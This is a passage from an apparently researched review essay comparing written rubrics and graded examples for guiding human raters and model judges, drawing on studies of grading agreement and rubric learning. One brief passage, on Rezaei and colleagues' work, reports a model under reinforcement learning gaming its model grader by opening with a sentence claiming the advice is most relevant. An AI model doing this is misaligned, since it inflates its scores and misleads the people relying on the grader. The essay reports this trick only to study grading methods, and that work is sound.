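As the calculation would predict, extra ambiguous examples did not help. The task was recalling facts, not grading, so the size of the gap may be different for judges. Tong and colleagues also ran a cleaner test with arithmetic, in which small models were trained to work out whether a hidden operation was addition, subtraction or multiplication. The pair (0, 0) gives 0 under all three, so, like the perfect answer marked "pass", it does not help to tell them apart. The models identified the operation faster when more of the examples gave a different result for each operation.

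A judge may also do better than the teaching dimension suggests by asking why the expert chose these examples. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), people moved through a grid of coloured tiles, either to do the task or to show someone else how it worked. The people showing the task visited a greater variety of safe tiles and retraced their steps more often, which gave a learner more information. A judge who expects such help could infer the whole release rule from the first example in the table, since a helpful physician would have no other reason to show such a bare answer. But this expectation is a mistake when the expert has chosen less carefully. Given only the gold answer, a judge who assumes that everything in it is there for a reason will fail a safe answer for leaving out the medicines.

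### New cases and new rules

A written criterion can decide cases that resemble none of the examples. If a patient writes in about a headache after a fall, a judge who knows that answers must warn against driving can check for the warning at once. But experts leave things out. In the teaching experiments of *Show or Tell?* (2020), language was more precise than demonstrations when it worked, but demonstrations were more robust. Many teachers who used language told the learner straight away that pink circles were the most valuable objects, but mentioned only later or never that triangles were worthless.

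*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) compared the two methods using artificial agents that had to develop their own ways of teaching. Demonstrations worked better on easy tasks, but as tasks became harder, demonstrations got worse and language improved. Agents that learned from demonstrations also failed when they had little data. These agents were far simpler than today's language models, so the result is only suggestive.

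OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers of online safety systems traditionally train a classifier on thousands of posts labelled safe or unsafe under a policy. The classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from what the posts in each group have in common. OpenAI's newer models take the policy as input with each post, so a developer can revise the policy without retraining anything. OpenAI recommends them where a harm is new or developers have too few samples, but reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still perform better. With enough examples, a judge can learn a boundary that the written policy fails to convey, though few experts have time to label tens of thousands of answers.

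Suppose the physician in the headache case revises the standard in April to require that answers also explain the danger. With a written rule, the physician adds a line. With the three examples, the physician changes the first from pass to fail and adds a new pass that has only the three required features. That is also little work, but only if the examples were composed carefully. If the judge learned from a folder of 500 past verdicts, the physician has to reread every pass to find the ones that no longer qualify.

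Writing a standard down also lets the people subject to it inspect it. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model to behave, lists transparency, predictability and easier detection of violations among the advantages of clear rules over cultivated judgement. Anthropic also says that publishing the document lets people tell which behaviour it intended. A patient could object to a written rule that ignored people who live alone, but would struggle to find the same fault in a folder of graded answers.

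Writing a standard down can expose disagreement among experts. According to *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*, doctors writing checklists for medical exams often disagree about which items to include and how much each should count, particularly for physical examinations, where training and tradition shape opinion. If each doctor had graded alone, the same disagreement would have affected students' marks without anyone having to discuss it.

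### How well judges apply written criteria

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, tested whether models can apply experts' criteria as the experts would. They recruited 182 professionals in law and finance, who wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria for scoring the answers. Each task has its own rubric of 10 to 30 criteria. A criterion had to cover a single point, contain everything a judge needed to check it, and be clear enough that most readers would agree on whether an answer met it. One criterion, for a question about a bank's liquidity, requires at least three numerical early-warning triggers.

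To choose a judge, Akyürek and colleagues took answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 of the tasks. Two experts and each candidate model then marked every criterion as present or absent:

| Judge | Kappa with experts | Macro F1 with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| Another expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

Each model's figures are its average agreement with the two experts. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The second expert scored slightly higher on macro F1, which gives equal weight to "present" and "absent" verdicts. All three models date from 2025 and better ones have since replaced them, so model judges can probably do better than this.

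This is encouraging for an expert with a good checklist, who loses little more by giving it to a model than by giving it to a colleague. But a kappa of 0.589 between experts is modest, given that the people who wrote the criteria were told to write points on which readers would agree. Even yes-or-no questions evidently retain some of the vagueness Sadler described.

Criteria with more than two possible verdicts are harder to apply. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model, grade short science answers using a rubric and a reference answer. Kappa fell from 0.51 when the model chose between "correct" and "incorrect" to 0.34 when it chose among five labels. The five labels included "contradictory" and "irrelevant", so they were not simply finer steps on one scale.

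Raters may also follow conventions that nobody has put in the rubric. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that model judges came closest to human raters when a score level described something visible in the text. The judges matched raters less well, and all erred in the same direction, when the level's meaning seemed to depend on outside knowledge, such as how essays by other language learners usually read. One of several possible causes is that the judges read the rubric literally. If that is the main cause, the expert can partly fix the problem by writing the convention down.

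PRBench also tests transfer only to new answers on the same task, since a criterion about liquidity triggers doesn't help judge advice on a tenancy dispute. Akyürek and colleagues didn't compare these judges with judges who had examples or model answers instead, either. That comparison matters because in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), removing the criteria and score levels made no measurable difference once judges had the official answer.

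### Criteria and the overall verdict

Judges can agree on every criterion and still reach a verdict the expert would reject. PRBench gives each criterion a weight *w* between −10 and 10, with negative weights for faults, and scores an answer as

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i I_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

where *I* is 1 if the judge finds criterion *i* in the answer and 0 if not. Suppose the physician gives the referral to emergency care the maximum weight of 10 and the other five features weights that add up to 20. An answer that sends the patient to a GP but has the other five features scores 20/30, or 0.67. A curt "Go to A&E now" scores 10/30, or 0.33. Two judges could tick exactly the same boxes, with a kappa of 1, and both would prefer the dangerous answer. Adding a criterion that subtracts the maximum 10 points for sending the patient to a GP would only bring the two answers level.

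The weights cause the problem here, and checking whether judges agree on the boxes cannot detect it. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that this kind of sum assumes that each criterion contributes independently and in proportion to its weight, an assumption Sadler had already attacked. Agreement cannot reveal missing criteria either, because judges who share a list will all ignore whatever is not on it. Akyürek and colleagues asked other experts to review the criteria, and those experts endorsed 93.9 per cent of them as accurate, relevant and well constructed, but a list can pass that check and still omit the most important criterion.

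Medical examiners have encountered this problem with checklists. The title of Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, states the study's conclusion about psychiatry exams in which doctors interview and examine patients at a series of stations. The result could arise if an experienced doctor reaches the right diagnosis without asking every question on the list. Checklists may work better in other branches of medicine.

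Testing whether a rubric captures an expert's judgement requires having the expert grade whole answers without it, then comparing those grades with the rubric's totals. Agreement among judges cannot replace this comparison. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an editor model, working without human scores, clarified parts of a rubric on which a panel of model judges disagreed. The judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with humans.

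## The view that judges need both, and how combined designs work

Criteria and graded examples each leave the judge something to guess, so many people who build grading systems use both. In their view, criteria state what counts and examples show how much is enough.

To earn a 4 under the headache rubric, an answer must explain why the patient needs emergency care, but the rubric does not specify how much explanation is enough. Suppose the physician adds two graded drafts that both send the patient to emergency care and warn against driving. The draft that says the headache "needs checking at once" scores 3, and the one that says it "can come from bleeding around the brain" scores 4. A judge who also has the rubric can see that the explanation made the difference and roughly how much is needed for a 4. Without the rubric, a judge might conclude that the physician likes medical detail or a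 graver tone.

The calculation about teaching by example supports the same division of labour, since it assumed a judge who already knew which features might matter, and a rubric can list those features.

If judges need both, a judge given criteria and examples should agree with the expert more closely than a judge given only whichever of the two works better alone. Developers of combined systems seldom report how the judge did with each part alone, so it is often unclear which part produced the gain.

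### A rubric and one scored answer

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Xpertbench*, assembled 1,346 professional tasks from fields such as finance, law and education to test language models. To score the answers, the team, based at the technology company ByteDance, built a model judge called ShotJudge. It works in four steps:

1. A professional submits a task from his or her own work, together with a reference answer.
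2. A language model drafts a rubric, which experts then rewrite. Most rubrics have 15 to 40 yes-or-no checkpoints, each with a weight from 1 to 10.
3. GPT-5 answers the task. Experts mark each checkpoint as met or unmet and explain every mark, and senior experts review their work.
4. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the task, the rubric and GPT-5's answer with the experts' marks and explanations. It then marks another model's answer to the same task, and the final score is the weighted share of checkpoints met.

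One finance task asks for a comparison of two defence companies, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. One checkpoint requires the answer to put Lockheed's ratio of new orders to sales at about 1.16, within 2 per cent. A judge can apply this without an example. Another checkpoint requires the answer to relate differences between the companies' most profitable divisions to their technological barriers or market positions, but leaves unclear whether one sentence would be enough. The marked answer helps by showing the judge what GPT-5 wrote and whether the experts accepted it.

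But a single answer doesn't show exactly where the experts draw the line between passing and failing. If they passed GPT-5's sentence, the judge learns that this much is enough, but not whether less would do. If they failed it, the judge still has to guess how much more they wanted. A judge may also copy the peculiarities of its only example.

Liu and colleagues measured agreement as the rate at which ShotJudge and the experts agreed minus the rate at which they disagreed, and got 52 per cent. Rank reversals, where the judge prefers one answer and the expert prefers the other, lower this score. If every comparison counted as either an agreement or a disagreement, 52 per cent would mean 76 per cent agreement and 24 per cent disagreement. If ties counted as neither, the same score could come from 60 per cent agreement and 8 per cent disagreement, so it is hard to compare with accuracy or kappa.

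Liu and colleagues report that ShotJudge significantly outperformed zero-shot judges, which see no graded example, but they do not give the zero-shot judges' score or say whether those judges had the experts' rubric. The 52 per cent therefore describes how well the whole system worked, but readers cannot tell from it how much the scored answer contributed.

### Rules and remembered cases

Experts write the rubric and the example that ShotJudge uses. *MemAlign*, from the data software company Databricks, describes a system that builds both from an expert's comments on ordinary work. In one illustration, a database query reports revenue by type of customer. A model judge approves the query because it runs correctly, but the expert rejects it because it reads from raw tables instead of the company's certified version of the data and fails to leave out cancelled orders.

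In MemAlign, a language model turns the expert's comment into a general guideline, such as "Always prefer certified views over raw tables", and adds it to a list called semantic memory. The system also stores the case itself in episodic memory, giving priority to cases the judge got wrong. When new work arrives, the judge reads the original rubric, all the guidelines and, as precedents, the stored cases most similar to the new one (five of them in the company's main experiments).

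An expert who changes their mind can delete the outdated comment, and the system updates its memory to match. The physician would then not have to reread a folder of 500 verdicts after tightening the release rule.

In 2026, Databricks tested the method on Genie Code, its AI assistant that writes machine-learning notebooks (documents that combine code, results and commentary). In *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, Nosov, Martinović and colleagues had nine model judges each score a different aspect of a notebook as 1 (bad), 2 (average) or 3 (good). Human experts scored 50 notebooks with the same rubrics and briefly justified each score. On four of the nine aspects, the judges' scores differed from the experts' by more than 0.4 points on average, partly because the judges were too generous.

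The team then split the notebooks into four groups. It built the memories from three groups, tested the judges on the fourth, and rotated until every group had served as the test. It later repeated the experiment with the distilled guidelines but without the stored cases. A negative change in the table means that the judges moved closer to the experts:

| Aspect | Error with rubric only | Change with rules and cases | Change with rules alone |
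|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | 0.680 | −0.500 | −0.420 |
| Model use | 0.562 | −0.438 | −0.294 |
| Data imputation | 0.474 | −0.421 | none |
| MLflow logging | 0.062 | no significant change | +0.334 |

On data imputation (filling in missing values), the full system cut the error from 0.474 to 0.053, while distilled rules alone left it at its starting value, which was 0.455 in that run. On MLflow logging (recording experiments with a tracking tool), the judge was already close to the experts, and rules alone raised its error sharply, from 0.062 to 0.396.

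These results surprised Nosov and colleagues, who had expected the stored cases to be the weaker half because, with so few notebooks, the "most similar" case might not be similar at all. The one possible exception to their finding was data exploration, the aspect on which the human graders disagreed most. Removing the cases may have helped there, presumably because the cases reflected the graders' disagreements.

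The study used only 50 notebooks, and its data imputation results cover fewer, because judges scored imputation only when a dataset had missing values. If all the scores were whole numbers, the average errors of 0.474 and 0.053 would fit 19 notebooks, with the total error falling from nine points to one. (They would also fit 38 notebooks and a fall from 18 points to two.) The confidence intervals may also be too narrow. Nosov and colleagues describe drawing 100 notebooks at a time from the 50, and resampling at twice the original size narrows an interval by about 30 per cent. The largest improvements would probably survive a correction, but the borderline results deserve less trust.

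Databricks also has an interest in the outcome, since it developed both the product and the method. More importantly for choosing between rules and examples, the study did not test cases alone, so it shows that cases added a great deal to rules but not whether rules added anything to cases. An earlier Databricks experiment did test cases alone and found that removing either the rules or the cases lowered agreement, but it covered only one criterion, about interpreting industry jargon.

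The poor results from rules alone are also weak evidence about rules an expert has written. A language model generalised the tested rules from a few dozen comments, and a model can easily overgeneralise. For example, a comment that one notebook should have logged its results more fully might become a guideline that penalises every notebook with sparse logs.

Nosov and colleagues didn't try the simplest remedy for generous judges, adjusting their scores, as Sunkavalli did with essays. If the retrieved cases helped mainly by making the judges stricter, subtracting a constant from the scores might have produced much of the same improvement.

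A team outside Databricks has had some success with a similar design. Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, gave a model judge general guidelines, past cases and a third memory for cases near the boundary or where criteria conflict. Legal experts supplied 50 pieces of feedback. On 249 other answers, agreement (kappa) between GPT-5.4-nano and the majority vote of three legal experts rose from 0.620 to 0.742. The published figures imply that the judge caught 18 of 22 violations, up from 13, while its false alarms rose from five to seven. A panel of three judges with these memories reached 0.927. Cui and colleagues did not test the memories separately, and with only 22 violations, the whole gain comes from a handful of verdicts.

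### Testing each memory alone

*Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (Hassell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from Megagon Labs, included the condition that Databricks left out. The researchers tested the same two kinds of memory with six models on seven tasks. In three tasks, the models answered factual questions, such as which of two papers a medical article cites. In the other four, they predicted which of two games, books, anime series or films a particular user preferred.

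The model wrote the critiques itself, without any expert comments. It first answered a training question, then saw the correct answer and wrote a critique that restated that answer, explained why it was right, and drew a lesson for similar questions. Hassell and colleagues required the restatement because models sometimes kept their own wrong answer even after seeing the right one. For rules, the model summarised all its critiques into a list of advice. For cases, it retrieved the five most similar training questions, either with their critiques or with only the correct answers.

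The first column of figures below gives the average gain in accuracy over a model with no memory, across all models and tasks. The other two give average accuracy on the four preference tasks for a weaker and a stronger model:

| Guidance | Gain, all models and tasks | GPT-4o-mini, preferences | GPT-5, preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.5% | 52.5% |
| Rules only | 3.7 points | 56.8% | 62.9% |
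| Cases with correct answers | 3.5 points | 55.6% | 69.2% |
| Cases with critiques | 7.6 points | 64.1% | 69.5% |
| Cases with critiques, plus rules | 8.1 points | 65.1% | 69.6% |

The full combination scored highest, but the rules added only half a point to cases that already had critiques, well within the uncertainty of the two estimates. Attaching a critique to each case added about four points. On this evidence, words help most when they explain a particular example, as Sadler came to believe, and a separate list of general advice adds little more.

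GPT-5's results complicate that conclusion, because on the preference tasks it did almost as well with correct answers alone as with anything else. Hassell and colleagues suggest that a capable model may infer much of what a critique would add. GPT-4o-mini gained from the correct answers only when critiques accompanied them. The best models of late 2026 are far stronger than GPT-5, so explanations may help them less than the overall average suggests, but confirming this would require a new test.

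An expert's explanation may still be more useful than these critiques were. The model could derive everything in the critiques from the answers and its own knowledge, whereas a physician might explain that she failed a draft because patients who live alone have nobody to drive them. Databricks compared written feedback with labels alone and found that feedback worked slightly better when the system had five examples or fewer. The advantage shrank as the number of examples grew.

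Choosing between two films also differs from grading. The preference tasks are useful because the model cannot know the answer in advance, as with an expert's private standard, but they have no rubric, no levels of quality and nothing longer than a title to assess. A better test would have judges assess long written work using a rubric, examples or both, as researchers have done with classroom answers.

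### Turning comparisons into criteria

In the designs above, the expert scores work or comments on it. Other designs start from two responses to the same question. A language model compares them and writes down the important differences as criteria. The rubric therefore comes from examples that the judge may never see.

Two drafts for the headache patient might both recommend emergency care, but the physician prefers the second, which also tells the patient not to drive. A model asked how the drafts differ could propose the criterion "warns the patient against driving". The inference is easy because the drafts differ in only one respect, as well-chosen teaching examples do.

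Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, used comparisons to extend rubrics that people had written. They were training a language model by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the rubric is fixed, the model can learn to raise its score in ways the rubric's writers didn't foresee. For example, it can open with a sentence like "The following advice is the most relevant", which can lead a model grader to rate the advice as relevant.

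At each step, their system takes one answer to a question from the model in training and another from an earlier version of it. A second language model reads both answers and the existing rubric, lists differences the rubric does not cover, and writes them as new criteria with weights. The system does this for eight pairs, merges the duplicates, and adds about eight criteria for that question. A grader then applies the old and new criteria together.

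Their example is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives full marks to any answer that mentions that limewater turns milky. Two answers do this, but one adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an irrelevant remark about acid. Comparing them could yield one criterion rewarding the useful fact and another penalizing irrelevant detail.

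The trained model, Qwen-2.5-7B, was small. On AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares its answers with a reference model's, it won 46.4 per cent of comparisons after training with the human-written rubrics alone and 55.0 per cent with the added criteria. With criteria extracted from single answers instead of pairs, it won 48.1 per cent, so comparing answers seems to have helped. But model judges tend to favour long answers, and when the scoring corrected for length, the added criteria raised the win rate only from 28.0 to 30.4 per cent. On a set of difficult science questions, they raised accuracy from 36.2 to 38.1 per cent.

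Better training also doesn't show that the judge became more faithful to expert standards, because no expert chose between the paired answers. The second language model determined which differences mattered, so the new criteria reflected that model's standards. Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the distortion an incomplete rubric causes in each training step is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. The proof assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, which Sadler disputed, and it guarantees an improvement only if the added criteria actually contribute to quality.

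*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) started with 36,591 examples from HelpSteer3, a public dataset that records which of two responses people preferred. For each pair, a language model proposed criteria that distinguished the preferred response from the rejected one, and the system merged similar proposals into a shared bank of about a thousand criteria.

To compare responses *a* and *b* to a prompt *x*, the system calculates

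$$F(x, a, b) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i(x, a, b)$$

Here *z*ᵢ records how a model judge compares the two responses on criterion *i*. It runs from −1.25, if only *b* meets the criterion and the judge prefers *b*, to +1.25 in the opposite case. The weight *w*ᵢ is the criterion's general importance, and *α*ᵢ is its relevance to this prompt, which is zero for most criteria. The system chooses *a* if the total is positive. Training adjusts *α* and *w* so that the total favors the response people preferred.

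Suppose draft *a* warns the headache patient against driving but explains nothing, and draft *b* gives the explanation but no warning. The two values of *z* are +1.25 and −1.25, so with equal weights the total is zero and the drafts tie. If training has given the driving warning a combined weight (*α* times *w*) of 0.5 and the explanation 0.2, the total is 0.625 − 0.25 = 0.375, and draft *a* wins.

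After each round of training, the system looks for pairs that it still ranks wrongly or only narrowly gets right. A language model writes a plausible but slightly worse version of the preferred response, and the system searches these close pairs for further criteria. It then drops criteria that carry little weight or repeat others. The method's name comes from support vector machines, classifiers in which the cases nearest the boundary determine its position. Close cases were also the most informative in the calculation about the 64 standards.

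Sun and colleagues tested the result on RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs chosen because superficial features often mislead judges. With the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, as judge in every row, accuracy was:

| Source of the criteria | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No written criteria | 55.2% |
| Judge writes its own for each prompt | 59.0% |
| Support Vector Rubrics | 82.8% |
| People write them for each prompt | 83.1% |

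The learned criteria scored within 0.3 points of the human ones and 23.8 points above the judge's own. Across five models, four of which were not used in training, accuracy averaged 80.6 per cent with the learned criteria, against 57.3 per cent when each model wrote its own. Criteria learned with one judge therefore worked for others with little loss, at least when the task was to pick the better of two responses.

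This gain depended on more than the wording of the criteria. When Sun and colleagues kept the selected criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy fell from 82.8 to 64.3 per cent, the largest drop in any of their tests. It fell by 9.3 points when they asked the model what makes a good response instead of what separates the two responses being compared. Criteria phrased in general terms were evidently of limited use until their weights had been learned from thousands of examples. This is some of the best evidence that judges need both criteria and examples, although the examples were used in training, before the judge saw anything.

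The learned and human criteria reflected different standards despite their similar accuracy. They led to different outcomes on 26.8 per cent of the pairs, and when one set was wrong, the other was right about half the time. When a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement, the learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions over the revised text, because the bank had no criterion for whether a response did what the user asked. The learned criteria were also less accurate on safety, at 83.8 per cent compared with 92.5 per cent for the human criteria.

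Sun and colleagues found much less benefit outside RubricBench. On three broader sets of comparisons, the judge averaged 87.2 per cent with their method and 87.0 per cent without any rubric. Conveying a standard adds little when the judge's own choices already match people's.

### Worked examples in a rule document

Written rules and examples also appear together in documents meant mainly for people. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, including a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions. People and models using it face a problem similar to that of judges using a marking scheme, because they must apply its general principles to requests its writers never saw.

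OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes two aids for borderline cases. Decision rubrics list considerations to weigh. For example, a model acting on a user's behalf must balance getting the job done quickly against avoiding irreversible actions and unpleasant surprises. Concrete examples give a short request, usually with one answer that complies with the principle and one that violates it. OpenAI uses few examples and often places them near an important boundary.

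In one example, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer mentions heavy regulation and then sets out a plan. The violating answer first raises ethical questions, and a label identifies the fault as asking the user to justify the business ethically. The principle is to assume good intentions, but a well-meaning reader given only those words might still approve the second answer. With its label, the example closely resembles one of Sadler's triplets of work, verdict and explanation. It also shows the preferred style.

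OpenAI likens the Model Spec to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and so needs rulings to interpret it, an argument similar to Hart's. The company has also published test scenarios to check whether models follow the document as a whole. These tests do not compare models given only the principles with models also given the examples. The Model Spec therefore shows how a large organisation combines the two, but not how much the combination helps.

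### How much work each design takes

The designs demand very different amounts of human labelling:

| Design | What people supplied |
|---|---|
| ShotJudge | Rubrics for every task, plus 245 answers marked and explained checkpoint by checkpoint |
| MemAlign study | Rubrics, plus scores and short justifications for 50 notebooks on up to nine aspects each |
| Cui and colleagues | 50 pieces of legal feedback |
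| Hassell and colleagues | 250 correct answers per task |
| Rezaei and colleagues | 49,082 criteria for 3,364 training prompts |
| Sun and colleagues | Preferences between 36,591 pairs of responses |

These totals leave out the additional labels that researchers needed to test the results, and the labels they do count have different uses. ShotJudge's rubrics average 17 checkpoints, so 245 answers would require about 4,200 explained marks if those tasks are typical. This took so much work that Liu and colleagues used the judge on only 245 of their 1,346 tasks. Each marked answer helps with one task, which makes sense for a benchmark, where the team scored 14 models on the same questions, but suits the physician poorly because the next patient will ask about something else.

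The comments experts give MemAlign also apply to new work of the same kind, and one expert could write 50 of them. The physician could comment on drafts during an ordinary week, and MemAlign could build the guidelines from her comments. She would still need to check those guidelines against new drafts, because distilled rules worsened the scores for MLflow logging.

No one person could express 36,591 preferences, and a dataset pooled from many people conveys their shared taste rather than one physician's standard. However, *JudgmentBench*, from the data company Snorkel AI, reports that experts' preferences between pairs recovered the intended order of quality more reliably than their rubric scores did, and at lower cost. It found the same pattern with model graders.

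A preference shows only which of two pieces of work is better. The physician might prefer one draft to another even though both would leave a patient with a brain bleed at home. Criteria learned from her preferences could therefore rank every draft correctly without showing which ones are safe to send. To set the release threshold, she has to mark some drafts as fit or unfit to send.

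## Human raters given sample essays or scoring criteria

Researchers who study writing tests compared sample essays with written criteria long before anyone used a language model as a grader. Raters, the people who score the work, disagree a great deal without guidance. In 1961, Diederich and colleagues asked 53 people from several professions to grade 300 texts with no criteria or examples. The average correlation between raters ranged from 0.22 among business executives to 0.41 among English teachers, and every text received at least five different grades.

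### Placing a letter on a benchmark scale

*Benchmark rating procedure, best of both worlds?* (Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh, 2023) compared three ways of guiding raters. Thirty-four Dutch primary school children each wrote two letters to a fictional company about a problem with a promotion, one about points on candy bars and the other about Smurfs from the supermarket. Thirty-six undergraduates scored the letters without training, each using one method on one topic.

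Eleven raters gave each letter an overall mark from 1 to 10. They had a list of five criteria (content, structure, style, the conventions of a formal letter, and mechanics such as spelling) but could weigh them as they liked. Thirteen used a checklist of 15 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the child mentions the eight points already collected, and the score was the number of yes answers.

The other twelve used benchmark texts, which are examples fixed at points on a scale. An average letter was set at 100, two better ones at 115 and 130, and two worse ones at 85 and 70. Three jurors had scored a large set of letters earlier, and the researchers picked letters that were typical of each level and whose scores the jurors had closely agreed on. A note explained why each letter was placed at its point on the scale.

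The rater reads a new letter and decides which benchmarks it falls between and how near it is to each. A letter that is clearly better than the one at 100 but not quite as good as the one at 115 might get 110. Raters can also score a letter above 130 or below 70.

The notes used the same five criteria that the overall-impression group had, so the two groups differed mainly in whether they saw graded letters, although they also used different scales. Nobody saw graded letters without explanations, so the experiment can show what examples add to criteria but not how well examples work alone.

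### Agreement on order and agreement on level

Bouwer and colleagues first measured how consistently raters using the same method ordered the letters. The figures below are estimates for a single rater, where 1 would mean perfect consistency:

| Method | Candy letters | Smurf letters |
|---|---|---|
| Overall impression | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Benchmark texts | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Checklist | 0.64 | 0.54 |

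None of the differences between methods was statistically significant, and the benchmark texts came joint first on one topic and last on the other. Averaging over several raters helped far more than changing the method. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

so three raters at 0.48 reach 0.74 together. Bouwer and colleagues treated 0.70 as acceptable. No method reached it with one rater, and every method did with three.

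Like correlation, this measure ignores severity. To include it, Bouwer and colleagues divided all the variation in scores by its source:

| Source of variation | Overall impression | Benchmark texts | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some children write better than others | 23% | 33% | 28% |
| One topic gets higher scores | 6% | 6% | 0% |
| A child does better on one topic than on the other | 10% | 18% | 27% |
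| Some raters are stricter than others | 35% | 8% | 8% |
| Everything else, including chance | 26% | 35% | 37% |

Differences in severity made up more than a third of the variation among raters who relied on an overall impression, but only 8 per cent in the other two groups. Raters evidently could not tell from a list of five criteria what level of work deserved a 6. Adding graded letters mostly solved this problem, as Sadler would have predicted. Breaking the criteria into 15 yes-or-no questions also mostly solved it, which he would not have predicted.

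The difference matters whenever a score has to clear a fixed threshold. For letters on one topic, the first and third rows together represent real differences in quality. If severity counts as error, the published shares give a single rater a reliability of 33/(33 + 35 + 26) = 0.35 for overall impressions, 0.54 for benchmark texts and 0.55 for the checklist. If severity is left out, the figures are 0.56, 0.59 and 0.60.

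These shares are uncertain because they come from only 11 to 13 raters per method. Only four people gave overall impressions of the candy letters, so one or two unusually harsh raters could account for much of the 35 per cent. Part of the benefit may also have come from the scale. Raters with benchmarks knew that an average letter was worth 100, and telling the other group that an average letter was worth, say, 5.5 might have brought their marks closer together without any examples.

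Bouwer and colleagues preferred benchmark texts to the checklist because checklist scores depended more on the topic (27 per cent against 18). They wanted to estimate how well a child writes in general, and one unusually good letter about Smurfs could skew that estimate. They estimated that benchmark scores would reach 0.70 with four letters per child and two raters, while the other methods would need a third rater. But by the same calculation, the checklist reaches 0.69 with two raters. An expert has even less reason to prefer the benchmarks if each piece of work should be scored on its own merits, as when the physician needs to know whether a particular answer to the headache question is safe to send.

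### New topics and new genres

Benchmark texts take time and expertise to assemble, and some Dutch researchers had suspected that each writing task would need its own set. In a second experiment, Bouwer and colleagues gave ten other undergraduates 15 minutes of training and had them score 120 texts. Five students used the candy benchmarks and five used the Smurf benchmarks. They first scored letters on the same topic as their benchmarks, then letters on the other topic, and finally letters in a different genre, which advised another child on how to get good marks for writing.

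The reliability of the five raters' average score was:

| Texts scored | Candy benchmarks | Smurf benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic and genre | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| New topic, same genre | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| New topic and genre | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Changing the topic made no significant difference. Changing the genre lowered reliability in both groups, though only the fall with the Smurf benchmarks was significant. Averaging over five raters makes the loss look small. Solving the formula for *r*ₖ for a single rater's reliability with the Smurf benchmarks gives about 0.67 on the original task, 0.70 on the new topic and 0.51 on the new genre. The raters also found the new genre harder. On a five-point scale where higher meant easier, they rated the original task 3.9, the new topic 3.5 and the new genre 1.3.

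Every rater scored the unfamiliar genre last, so tiredness may have caused some of the drop, and practice may have made it look smaller. More importantly, nobody scored the letters of advice without benchmarks. Raters without them might also have reached 0.51, in which case the Smurf letters did not help with that genre. On this evidence, the physician's graded headache answers could probably help judges score replies about chest pain, but they may not help with a different kind of document, such as a leaflet.

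### Choosing the better of two texts

Comparative judgement does without a scale. The rater reads two texts and says which is better, then reads another two, and a statistical model turns the choices into scores. If texts *a* and *b* have qualities *q*ₐ and *q*_b, the model gives the probability that a rater prefers *a* as

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{q_a}}{e^{q_a} + e^{q_b}}$$

Under the model, raters choose each of two equally good texts half the time, and choose a text that is one unit better about 73 per cent of the time. The texts' estimated qualities are the values that best fit all the choices. A rater's severity does not affect these estimates, because someone who thinks both texts are dreadful can still say which is worse.

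In *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*, Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024) compared pairwise comparison with benchmark rating on 183 texts in which Belgian schoolchildren described a school to an alien. Two undergraduates scored every text against five benchmarks. Two other groups of six made pairwise choices, about 225 per person. One of these groups had half an hour of training first, and the other had only written instructions. All the raters had the same written criteria.

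Reliability was 0.91 for the average of the two benchmark raters and 0.84 for one of them alone. It was 0.82 for the trained group making comparisons and 0.79 for the untrained one. Each person worked for about four hours, so the benchmark scores took roughly eight person-hours and each set of comparisons about 24, not counting the time spent preparing the benchmarks.

There were only two raters, and a different pair might have agreed much less. The researchers also standardised each rater's scores before comparing them, which removes differences in how strict the raters were. The 0.84 figure therefore can't be used to confirm that benchmarks make raters equally strict, which was their clearest advantage over general impressions in the earlier experiment.

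The two methods ordered the texts similarly, with a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark scores and those of the trained group. But they spread the texts out differently. The five benchmark texts were among those that raters compared in pairs, so each has a position under both methods (the researchers put the comparison scores on a similar scale, with a mean of 100):

| Benchmark text | Score from comparisons | Percentile, benchmark rating | Percentile, comparisons |
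|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 121 | 100 | 93 |
| 115 | 111 | 90 | 76 |
| 100 | 98 | 40 | 43 |
| 85 | 94 | 14 | 33 |
| 70 | 74 | 5 | 5 |

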